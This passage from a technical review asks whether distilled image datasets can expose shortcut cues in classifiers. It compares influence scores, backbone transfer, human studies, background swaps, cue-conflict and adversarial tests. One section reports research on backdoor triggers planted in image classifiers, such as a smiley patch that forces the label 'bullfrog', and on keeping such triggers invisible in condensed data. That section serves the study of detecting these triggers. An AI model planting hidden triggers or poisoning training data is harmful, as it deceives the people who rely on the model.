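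Adding between 2 and 50 real photographs per class to the ten distilled images could lower a network's accuracy, although adding real photographs to a real training set raised it considerably. A developer therefore can't reliably test for a shortcut by adding a few real photographs of bulldogs on mountains to a distilled set full of jungle and seeing whether the classifier starts to use the dog. If the classifier got worse, the cause might just be that real and distilled images combine badly.

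### Finding a cue by its influence

Yang and colleagues concluded that looking at distilled images gives "little insight" into what they contain, and tried an indirect method. They removed one distilled image $d$ from the set $S$, retrained the network, and measured how much the loss on a real test image $t$ changed:

$$\text{influence of } d \text{ on } t \;=\; \ell_t(S \setminus d) - \ell_t(S).$$

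Here $\ell_t(S)$ is the loss on test image $t$ after training on the whole distilled set $S$, and $\ell_t(S \setminus d)$ is the loss after training without the distilled image $d$. A large positive value means that $d$ helped the network classify $t$. The test images with the highest values, which are ordinary photographs, can then be inspected in place of $d$.

The scores were stable, correlating highly between training runs with different random seeds and fairly highly when the researchers replaced the other 99 distilled images with 100 real ones. They correlated only weakly with the feature-space similarity between the distilled image and the test image, so looking up the most similar photographs would not have given the same answer.

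To find what the influenced photographs had in common, the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe the object and background in each one. They listed the attributes that recurred in the answers for the most influenced photographs, then checked how well the influence scores identified photographs with each attribute. One distilled car image was associated with yellow cars and another with parking lots and garages. One distilled plane image was associated with runways, one bird image with blue sky, and another bird image with grassy fields. Several of these attributes are backgrounds, so the method can find the kind of cue sought in a shortcut diagnosis, even when nobody can interpret the distilled image by eye.

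This evidence is limited because the researchers compiled the list of attributes after seeing which photographs were influenced, and their table covers nine notable images out of 100. They also planted no misleading cue, so they had no known answer to check their findings against. A distilled car image that helps the network recognize cars in parking lots doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. It would if the network also labeled other things in parking lots as cars, which the influence scores don't measure.

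The method would need changes for sets with one image per class. Removing the only bulldog image leaves the classifier with no example of a bulldog, so the loss should rise on nearly every bulldog photograph. The size of the rise might still be informative. If the loss rose much more for bulldogs in the jungle than for bulldogs on the beach, the synthetic image would probably contain mostly jungle. Retraining a small probe on a fixed backbone would take little compute, but nobody has tried this on Spawrious. It would also require photographs with varied backgrounds, and a developer who has those can test the original classifier on them.

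### Transfer between backbones

Training a probe on a second backbone is another way to examine the images without inspecting them visually. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 with one image per class, first for Linear Gradient Matching and then for CLP-DD.

| Backbone used to distil | CLIP probe | DINO-v2 probe | EVA-02 probe | MoCo-v3 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 / 79.2 | 80.8 / 53.8 | 83.8 / 55.3 | 61.6 / 46.5 |
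| DINO-v2 | 77.0 / 46.8 | 91.5 / 89.2 | 86.8 / 54.0 | 78.8 / 52.0 |
| EVA-02 | 75.5 / 51.2 | 86.4 / 57.0 | 89.0 / 87.6 | 67.7 / 48.4 |
| MoCo-v3 | 65.6 / 45.6 | 86.6 / 57.2 | 82.3 / 54.1 | 83.4 / 83.9 |

Cazenavette and colleagues relate how well synthetic images transfer between two backbones to how similarly the backbones arrange images in their feature spaces. They measure this alignment as the fraction of an image's nearest neighbours that the two spaces share. CLIP and MoCo-v3 have the lowest alignment, at 0.18, and DINO-v2 and EVA-02 the highest, at 0.39. To measure transfer, they distil the full ImageNet with one backbone and use a second to assign each test image to the class of the nearest synthetic image. The normalised accuracies range from 46.6 for images distilled with CLIP and tested on MoCo-v3 to 95.5 for images distilled with DINO-v2 and tested on EVA-02.

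Across all 12 combinations, the published numbers give a correlation of about 0.83 between alignment and transfer. This is strong, but it is based on only six distinct pairs of backbones. Alignment is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why images distilled with EVA-02 score 86.1 on DINO-v2 while images distilled with DINO-v2 score 95.5 on EVA-02. The researchers suggest that the quality of the distilling backbone matters too, since DINO-v2 has the best accuracy on the full data and its images transfer best on average.

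With CLP-DD, transfer scores are largely unrelated to alignment. EVA-02 shares many more neighbours with DINO-v2 than with CLIP, but its probes score between 54.0% and 55.3% whichever other backbone produced the images. Images distilled with DINO-v2 average 50.9% on the other three backbones, compared with about 61% for one random real photograph per class. The data and backbones are the same as for Linear Gradient Matching, so a low transfer score can come entirely from the distillation method.

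Poor transfer therefore has two possible explanations. The first backbone might rely on a private cue, a real property of the photographs, such as a fine texture in the fur, that it encodes strongly and the second backbone hardly encodes. Or the optimisation might have overfitted to the first backbone by finding pixel patterns that push its features in the right direction but occur in no photograph. A private cue could affect a classifier in use, because the cue also occurs in the pictures that the classifier will process, whereas a developer can learn nothing about those pictures from an overfitted pattern.

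A developer can partly separate overfitting from a private cue by changing the distillation method and keeping the backbones fixed. When Cazenavette and colleagues restored the altered copies, average transfer rose from 33.3% to 77.8%, so most of the original failure was overfitting. Peng and colleagues found something similar when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error in CLP-DD. Accuracy on DINO-v2 fell only from 89.2% to 88.3%, but the average on the other three backbones fell from 50.9% to 37.5%. A gap that remains under every setting is more likely to come from a private cue. The 61.6% accuracy for images distilled with CLIP and tested on MoCo-v3 might be such a case, but nobody has identified a cue that would explain it.

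Good transfer doesn't show whether the images contain a shortcut either. Most backbones can probably encode jungle and snow, so a distilled set that contained only landscapes might transfer very well to any of them, as long as the test photographs had the usual landscapes. A high score would mean that many backbones can use the cue in the images, but it could still be the wrong cue.

### Can people name a planted trigger?

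The best template for a human test comes from work on trojans, also called backdoors, which are associations planted in a network so that a particular trigger in an image leads to a wrong label. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) judged image-synthesis methods by whether they helped people find such triggers. The researchers had planted the trojans themselves, so they knew the right answer in each case.

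They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with 12 triggers of three types. Four were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the photograph as a bullfrog. Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were objects that occur naturally in some photographs, such as a fork, which made the network classify the photograph as a cicada. The patches and styles worked 82 to 100% of the time on held-out images, and the natural objects 31 to 43% of the time. Members of the public would easily recognise what each trigger shows, so a failure to name one can be attributed to the synthesised images.

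Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. For every trigger, each method produced 100 images, and they kept the ten with the best loss. The best of the existing methods optimises patches through an image generator, which keeps the results closer to natural images. They conclude that synthesis methods have a lot of room for improvement, but still rate them above attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even when the image already contained the trigger, most of 16 attribution methods struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

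Their warnings about synthesised images apply to distilled sets too. People often find the images hard to describe, and even when they can describe one, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern that happens to accompany the readable content. For example, a landscape could be visible in an image distilled with MoCo-v3 but contribute less to the probe's training than a fine texture on top of it. For this reason, one of the two new methods searches for natural images instead of synthesising them.

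Their method also differs from distillation in that it searches for images that set off a behaviour in one finished network, whereas Linear Gradient Matching searches for images that train new probes. Commenters on an online forum have still suggested that dataset condensation could expose planted triggers, because the condensed images summarise the whole training set. This is plausible for some triggers. Casper and colleagues pasted each patch into one in 3,000 training photographs. If that proportion refers to all 1.3 million, about 430 pictures with a smiley were labelled "bullfrog", alongside about 1,300 genuine bullfrogs. The smiley would then appear in a quarter of the class and shift the class average noticeably, so a distilled bullfrog should contain some trace of it, though a person might not notice it. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted triggers can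 also be kept invisible in condensed data.

### Cues that nobody has pointed out

Someone looking for a shortcut usually doesn't know which one to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined how much this matters. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-ray images or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class in which the cue had been planted. They classed a model as spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time for one of the cues, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

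They then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that matter to the prediction.
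- TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined.
- Training point ranking shows the training images that influenced the prediction most.

They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for use, and gave their reasons.

None of the explanations helped the group that had not been told about the cues. In the group that had been told, only TCAV showed signs of working, and only for cues visible in the image. The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect in the researchers' separate measurements too. In those measurements, attribution methods produced similar explanations for models that relied on the cue and models that did not, so these methods can raise false alarms.

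Cazenavette and colleagues interpreted MoCo-v3's dog images under the easier condition, since they already knew which landscape went with each breed and that the model had done badly. Someone who saw the four images without this knowledge might also notice the landscapes, which are large and familiar, but might equally think the images were just poor. A blurred background would probably be much harder to find, since synthetic images look unnatural anyway and a viewer has no sharp version for comparison.

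*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a way to measure this ability that allows comparisons between different types of explanation. But a person might not notice a cue even when an explanation contains enough information to reveal it, so such a measure could not replace a test with people.

### Newer ways to test readers

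Two recent studies of feature visualisation, which synthesises images to show what a part of a network responds to, use designs that would also work for distilled sets. In the user study of *VITAL* (2025), participants saw ten sets of reference images and rated on a five-point scale how interpretable the synthesised images were and how well they reflected the reference images. This is a fair way to compare synthesis methods, but the reference images show participants what the synthesised images should depict, and a developer searching for an unknown shortcut has no such images.

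*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer with a blinded pilot study of 100 randomly chosen features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside a network. (A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into parts meant to be easier to interpret.) For each feature and synthesis method, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four images with no text and no indication of the method. They described in their own words what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers also measured how similar the descriptions were in CLIP's feature space for text. Human and AI raters both gave EnergyDPS the highest scores.

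Agreement between raters is weaker evidence than a correct answer. Six raters could all write "snow" because the images clearly show snow, even if the feature responds to something else. This can't be checked for the study's random features, which have no known correct answer, unlike the triggers Casper and colleagues planted.

AI raters could screen thousands of distilled images cheaply, but they may not be a good substitute for people. Many models that describe images, including LLaVA, process them with a version of CLIP. Such a model might recognise the contents of an image distilled with CLIP that looks like noise to a person. That could help find cues, but it would not show that developers can find them by eye, and the model might not do the same for images distilled with MoCo-v3.

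A proper test for distilled sets could combine these designs. Researchers would distil the same dog photographs with landscapes matched to classes completely, mostly or not at all, and show the results to people who know nothing about the matching. Participants would write down what seems to distinguish each class and say whether they would trust a classifier trained on the data. A second group would see one centroid photograph per class instead, because real photographs also show the landscapes and are far easier to produce.

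The scoring would have to separate whether people correctly name the cue in the image from whether the classifier trained on the full data relies on that cue. In the two-backbone example, a participant who answered "background" would have described the image correctly whether the pairing was strong or total, but would have been right about the fully trained probe only when the pairing was total.

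## Comparison with tests on shifted images

The usual way to find out whether a classifier relies on a cue is to change the cue in the test images and count the unchanged classifier's errors. This tests the model that a developer plans to release and gives a numerical result. The main drawback is that, in most designs, somebody has to decide in advance which cue to change.

### Worst-group accuracy

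Testers usually divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. If the classifier gets a share $\text{acc}_g$ of the $n_g$ images in group $g$ right, then over $n$ images in total

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g.$$

The average can hide a failure in a small group. In this invented example, two classifiers sort 1,000 photographs of cows and camels.

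| Group | Images | Classifier A correct | Classifier B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on pasture | 480 | 475 (99%) | 432 (90%) |
| Cows in the desert | 20 | 4 (20%) | 18 (90%) |
| Camels in the desert | 470 | 465 (99%) | 423 (90%) |
| Camels on pasture | 30 | 9 (30%) | 27 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 953 (95.3%) | 900 (90.0%) |

Classifier A has higher average accuracy than B, but its worst-group accuracy is 20%, against 90% for B. A gets most animals wrong when the landscape is unusual, which lowers its average only slightly because just 5% of the pictures have an unusual landscape.

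The worst group is often small, which makes its measured accuracy imprecise. If a classifier gets 4 of 20 images right, its true accuracy on that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds therefore include many more bias-conflicting images in the test set than in the training set.

A low score doesn't identify the cause either. On Waterbirds, a classifier that always predicts "landbird" has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and so does one that uses only the background. The first gets waterbirds wrong on both backgrounds, while the second gets both kinds of bird wrong on mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy for all four groups would therefore have shown whether the distilled probes that scored close to 77.8% always predicted "landbird".

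### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, which were of the same class in one version and of a random class in another. Accuracy differed between the two versions by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 for networks trained on the nine classes alone.

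The same-class version serves as a control for the damage done by cutting and pasting. One of the ImageNet-trained networks scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Its total loss of 19.9 points splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{96.2 - 76.3}_{19.9} \;=\; \underbrace{96.2 - 82.3}_{13.9\ \text{(editing)}} \;+\; \underbrace{82.3 - 76.3}_{6.0\ \text{(class of the background)}}.$$

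Without the control, a tester would have overestimated the network's dependence on the background's class more than threefold. (The 13.9 points may include some effect of the background too, since another dog's garden may suit this dog less well.)

The result also depends on which backgrounds the tester chooses. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the gaps and pasted in objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They ranked the pairings of object and background from closely related to unrelated, using the weights that ten trained classifiers had learned for each class. All 35 models they tested were less accurate on the least related pairings than on the most related, by about 9 to 19 points. The gap remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for visible edges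 around it.

However, on some backgrounds, mostly scenes related to people, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. The curves also looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured relatedness by the classes' names or their place in a dictionary-like hierarchy. So two testers could each choose a reasonable way to swap backgrounds and get rather different results for the same classifier.

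An error on a swapped background also does not prove that the model failed to detect the object. In one vision transformer, the researchers found errors where many small patches of the image still pointed to the correct class but the final answer was wrong. However, most of the decline in accuracy came from images with little sign of the object in any patch.

### Watermarks on chest X-rays

When the cue is a mark, testers can add it to images without cutting anything out. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five diagnoses and stamped the symbols onto training X-rays. The symbols matched the diagnoses in 81% of the images and did not match them in 9%, and the other 10% had no symbols. They then made two versions of a test set of 234 X-rays. In one, the symbol for a diagnosis appeared on the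 X-rays of every patient who had it, and in the other, on the X-rays of every patient who did not.

The researchers compared an ordinary supervised network with one trained like CLIP, by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports. They then trained both a little further on unmarked X-rays from another collection. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a random patient with the diagnosis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the two the wrong way round gives 0.

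| First training stage | No symbols in the test | Symbols agree | Symbols disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, unmarked X-rays | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Supervised, marked X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, unmarked X-rays | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| CLIP-style, marked X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

These results are unusually clear evidence of a shortcut. Adding the symbols hardly changed the predictions of networks trained without them, so their presence alone does not disrupt a network. The supervised network trained on marked X-rays almost always predicted the class the symbol indicated, and further training on unmarked images did not eliminate this reliance.

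Removing a cue can be a much weaker test than reversing it. Before the further training, the supervised network trained on marked X-rays had an AUC of 0.872 on X-rays without symbols, slightly higher than the 0.866 of the network trained on unmarked X-rays, so a developer who tested it only on clean images would have found nothing wrong. With contradictory symbols, its AUC was 0.001. The network had evidently learned to recognise the diseases as well, probably because some training images had no symbols, but it relied on the symbol instead whenever one was present.

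Palepu and Beam concede that the link they planted is probably stronger than in a typical dataset. Their test also assumes that the tester knows what the mark looks like. If the tester does know, the test works for a mark of any size, whereas the random crops in Linear Gradient Matching could remove a small mark from the distilled image.

### Images generated to vary one cue

When a cue is hard to paste into an image or cut out of it, testers can now generate images with and without the cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For instance, an umbrella in a picture can lead such a model to answer that it is raining when the sun is visibly shining.

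The researchers began with the errors of one model, GPT-4o, and narrowed them down in several steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. The researchers asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a spurious cue and what the cue was. It proposed 1,717 cases, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. People checked that the pictures matched their descriptions.
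4. The researchers kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues.

The last step is less strict than it sounds, because a 30-point gap is only three pictures out of ten. If a model were right 80% of the time with or without the cue, chance alone would produce such a gap about 8% of the time. With three models making independent errors, about a fifth of harmless cues would pass. Most of the 124 cues probably do lower accuracy, however, because models that played no part in the selection also did badly on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered 37.4% of questions correctly on pictures with the cue, compared with 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

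The design relies on the generator changing nothing important except the cue. A picture with an umbrella may also have a greyer sky or more people, because umbrellas and grey skies go together in the generator's training data. A test like this can therefore introduce a spurious correlation of its own. The same approach should work for ordinary classifiers, but Yang, Lee and colleagues tested only models that answer questions.

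### Cue conflict and cue suppression

Some cues, such as the texture of an animal's skin, are part of the object and harder to swap than a background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories and showed them to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs).

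If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that match either shape or texture, was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50. The network followed texture in the other 77.9% of those answers. Because the measure leaves out answers that match neither cue, a model with 600 shape answers and 200 texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 60 and 20, even though the second matched either cue in only 80 of the 1,280 images.

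Later studies dispute that these pictures test texture fairly. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture covers the background as well as the object. When the researchers whitened the background and gradually restored it, the network's preference for texture rose in proportion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the two cues are not clearly separated.

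Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same objection about the background and add two others. The "texture" also contains colour and pieces of outline, so a network that follows it may be using those. People in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, and they removed colour. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local parts. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

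| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. People still recognised most of the shuffled pictures, so the basic ResNet-50's low score does not simply mean that the pictures were impossible. But the evidence about texture is weaker than the title suggests. On the researchers' own scale, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, so the network may have kept 80% of its accuracy by using what remained. They also chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. Such pictures may contain several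 strong cues, in which case losing any one of them would reduce accuracy only slightly.

The two results are compatible, because a network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still perform reasonably well without texture when the shape is intact. Cue-conflict tests measure which cue the network follows, while suppression tests measure how well it performs without one of them. A developer who fears that a cue will mislead the classifier needs a cue-conflict test, and one who expects the cue to be absent needs a suppression test.

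The choice of cue also matters. Burgert and colleagues found that the performance of networks trained on medical images fell most when colour was lost, and that networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the others did. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that the different styles of their synthetic images help show whether a backbone focuses on structure, texture or colour. Suppressing each cue in a probe's test images would check this directly, but they did not do so.

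### Drops in accuracy that have other causes

Noise, blur and strange renderings lower the accuracy of almost any classifier, including one that relies entirely on the right cue. If a picture of a dog is so noisy that the shape of its head disappears, a network that depends on the head will fail. Geirhos and colleagues had this problem in their first experiments, where CNNs did badly on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have failed because the texture was missing or because they had never seen a line drawing in training. Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict pictures partly to avoid this ambiguity.

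Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, state that corrupted images alone do not make a shortcut benchmark. They study knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, and they produce no synthetic images. For one pair of networks, their method for suppressing shortcuts did slightly worse on corrupted images than standard distillation, with an error score of 94.2 against 93.7. They attribute this mainly to poorly placed boundaries between classes. The difference is small, but it illustrates that a model can do worse on corrupted images for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

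Two checks help distinguish reliance on a shortcut from difficulty with unfamiliar images. The first is to test control images that differ from the originals just as much but keep the usual cue, like Xiao and colleagues' images with same-class backgrounds. The second is to look at which wrong classes the classifier predicts. If it relies on landscapes, it should mistake a bulldog on a mountain for the breed that usually appears on mountains, as Lynch and colleagues' network did, whereas general confusion should spread its mistakes across more breeds.

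### Cues that identify a dataset

All of these designs start from a suspected cue, but datasets also differ in ways that nobody has listed. Torralba and Efros (2011) showed this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using three large datasets that were meant to be diverse (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and about 45% for people.

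These experiments show that distinguishing cues exist, but accuracy alone isn't enough to identify them. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the cues in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They reduced the images to one kind of information at a time, such as outlines or colours, and measured how well a network could still classify the images by dataset. They also used language models to describe each dataset.

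A cue that identifies an image's source dataset becomes harmful only when the source is correlated with the label. This can easily happen when developers merge datasets. If most of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, anything typical of that hospital's images predicts pneumonia. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations sampling-induced and attributes them to selection bias.

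A test on shifted images can reveal shortcut reliance even if nobody has identified the cue. For example, a developer can leave one hospital's images out of the training data and test the classifier on them. A large drop in performance would suggest that the classifier relies on something specific to the other hospitals, although the new hospital's images may also be harder or less familiar. The developer would still not know which property to remove.

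Distilled sets could in principle supply this missing information. If the labels were dataset names, Linear Gradient Matching would produce one image for each dataset, and that image should show whatever separates the dataset's average features from the others'. None of the distillation studies described so far tried this. The method might miss some of the most useful cues, because datasets can differ in sharpness, compression or colour balance, and the added noise, random crops and decorrelated colours in the standard settings work against such patterns. People also did poorly in Liu and He's experiment, and a cue that they overlook in real photographs may be no easier to recognise in a synthetic image.

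### The two approaches side by side

The table treats inspecting a distilled set and training a new probe on it as separate methods.

| | Test on shifted images | Distilled set, inspected by eye | Distilled set, used to train a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The developer's trained classifier | The training data as encoded by the backbone | A new probe trained on the synthetic images |
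| Needs a named cue? | Usually, except with data from a new source | No | Yes, to choose the test images |
| Needs shifted images? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output | A number, with a margin of error | A picture that someone has to interpret | A number |
| Cost | Making or collecting the images, then one pass through the classifier | Minutes to hours of computing, then a few minutes of looking | The same computing, plus the shifted images |
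| Typical error | Mistakes unfamiliar images for a shortcut, or never tests the right cue | Shows a cue that the classifier barely uses, or a pattern that people misread | Exaggerates the classifier's reliance on the cue |

The right-hand column is of little use for diagnosis, since anyone with shifted images can test the original classifier. Computation matters little for small datasets. Xia and colleagues call the computation that Linear Gradient Matching requires "prohibitive", but their faster method removes much of that objection.

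In the one published case, Cazenavette and colleagues inspected the synthetic images after the shifted test had already shown that MoCo-v3 fails on Spawrious. They write that the images "hint as to why". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that distilled datasets can predict, among other things, sensitivity to spurious correlations. To support that claim, someone would have to inspect the images and write down which backbones will fail before running the test.

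Distilled sets are most useful when a correlation has no exceptions and nobody suspects it. Suppose every bulldog in the available data stands in jungle. Held-out images from the same collection have the same flaw, so the classifier makes few errors on them and the developer has no reason to investigate. The developer can't build a shifted test without first suspecting the jungle. A synthetic bulldog that consists mostly of leaves could raise that suspicion, and the earlier two-backbone example suggests that it would often be correct when the correlation is total.

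But other methods can suggest cues too. Centroid photographs would also show the jungle and would be much easier to recognise, but they don't indicate what the backbone encodes strongly.

A developer can also find candidate cues by grouping the misclassified images and looking for what each group has in common. The work on SpuriVerse shows that errors can lead to cues nobody had listed, although people had to reject nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's suggestions. The approach needs errors to study, so it would fail for the bulldogs that always appear in jungle.

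Basic attribution maps don't require the classifier to make errors. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, developed a version that automatically suggests potential spurious correlations. For each class, they train a small model to predict, from the classifier's internal activity, which images the classifier will get wrong. They use this model to map the features typical of the class, and flag an image if this map differs greatly from an ordinary attribution map. The method pointed to tennis courts as a cue for racquets and railway tracks as a cue for trains. It reported potential spurious correlations at a rate of roughly 35 to 40% in each of three test sets, but many were repeats of the same few cues. Dammu and Shah did not have people check how many were real, leaving that to future work.

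They also acknowledge that their method can mistake a cue for a proper feature of the object when the data contain no counter-examples. Error analysis fails in the same situation, and a distilled set should do best there. Ordinary attribution maps might still highlight the jungle in that case, but such maps did not help the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

None of these studies compares how well the methods suggest cues that a classifier might rely on. A fair comparison would count wrong suggestions as well as right ones, since each has to be tested on shifted images. With generated images, a test may take as few as 20 pictures per cue, so a developer could tolerate a fair number of wrong suggestions from any of these methods.

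## Comparison with adversarial tests

Tests on shifted images change a feature that a person chose, such as the landscape behind a dog. In most adversarial tests, an algorithm searches for the change that harms the classifier most, and people usually can't see that change. A classifier can fail such a test without relying on a shortcut, or pass it while relying heavily on one. Adversarial research still matters for distilled sets because it showed that constructed training images can teach a network cues that people don't see.

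### Three meanings of "adversarial"

An adversarial example usually means an image whose pixels someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Natural adversarial images are unedited photographs that researchers select because a model misclassifies them. Cazenavette and colleagues use the word in a third sense when they call Spawrious and Waterbirds "adversarial datasets", because the makers of these datasets tied each class to a background but did not optimise the images to fool a particular model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats such research datasets as one source of intentional spurious correlations. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants the correlation.

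A classifier that mistakes a bulldog on a mountain for a dachshund probably relies on the landscape. A natural adversarial image can be hard for many other reasons, such as poor light or an unusual angle. In the SpuriVerse study, for example, reviewers traced fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors to a spurious cue, though they checked only the cases that GPT-4o itself had proposed. The model used to select natural adversarial images gets all of them wrong by construction, so its score on them doesn't measure how often it fails in general.

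### Tiny changes and shortcuts in a linear classifier

For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with label $y$, an attack with small pixel changes looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, $\ell$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the limit applies to the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it applies to the largest change in any single value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the worst change that the attack can find.

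For a linear classifier with weights $w$, features $z$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst change has an exact formula. An $\ell_2$ attack on the features can lower the score $y\,w \cdot z$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the classifier withstands it if

$$\frac{y\, w \cdot z}{\|w\|_2} > \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. This distance does not depend on whether the features that determine it belong to the object or the background.

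In the two-backbone example, a shape feature always matched the class and a background feature matched it in 95% of images. The table shows four invented classifiers, each using only one of the features, and an attack with a budget of 1.

| Feature used | Size of the feature | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | ±4 | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | ±0.5 | 0% | 100% |
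| Background | ±4 | 95% | 0% |
| Background | ±0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The classifier in the second row is extremely fragile but has no shortcut. The one in the third row withstands the attack on every bias-aligned image, yet it depends entirely on the background. Swapping the background would change the feature by 8, far beyond the attack's budget, so the attack never tests this dependence. In a real system the attack changes pixels, and the backbone may turn tiny pixel changes into large feature changes. Fragility then depends on the backbone as well as the probe, but it is still different from shortcut reliance.

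Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, used real photographs to produce a case like the third row. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most in the other five a slight green one. Strengthening the link between tint and class made the trained networks more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the tints, so robust accuracy alone favoured the networks trained with the stronger spurious cue.

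### Training sets with only robust or only non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many attacks work by altering real cues. For two classes, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

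A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people don't notice.

To test whether such features matter, the researchers built new training sets from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network, which learns from images that an attack alters afresh at every step. For each photograph $x$, they took another training photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

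$$\min_{x_r} \; \big\|g(x_r) - g(x)\big\|_2,$$

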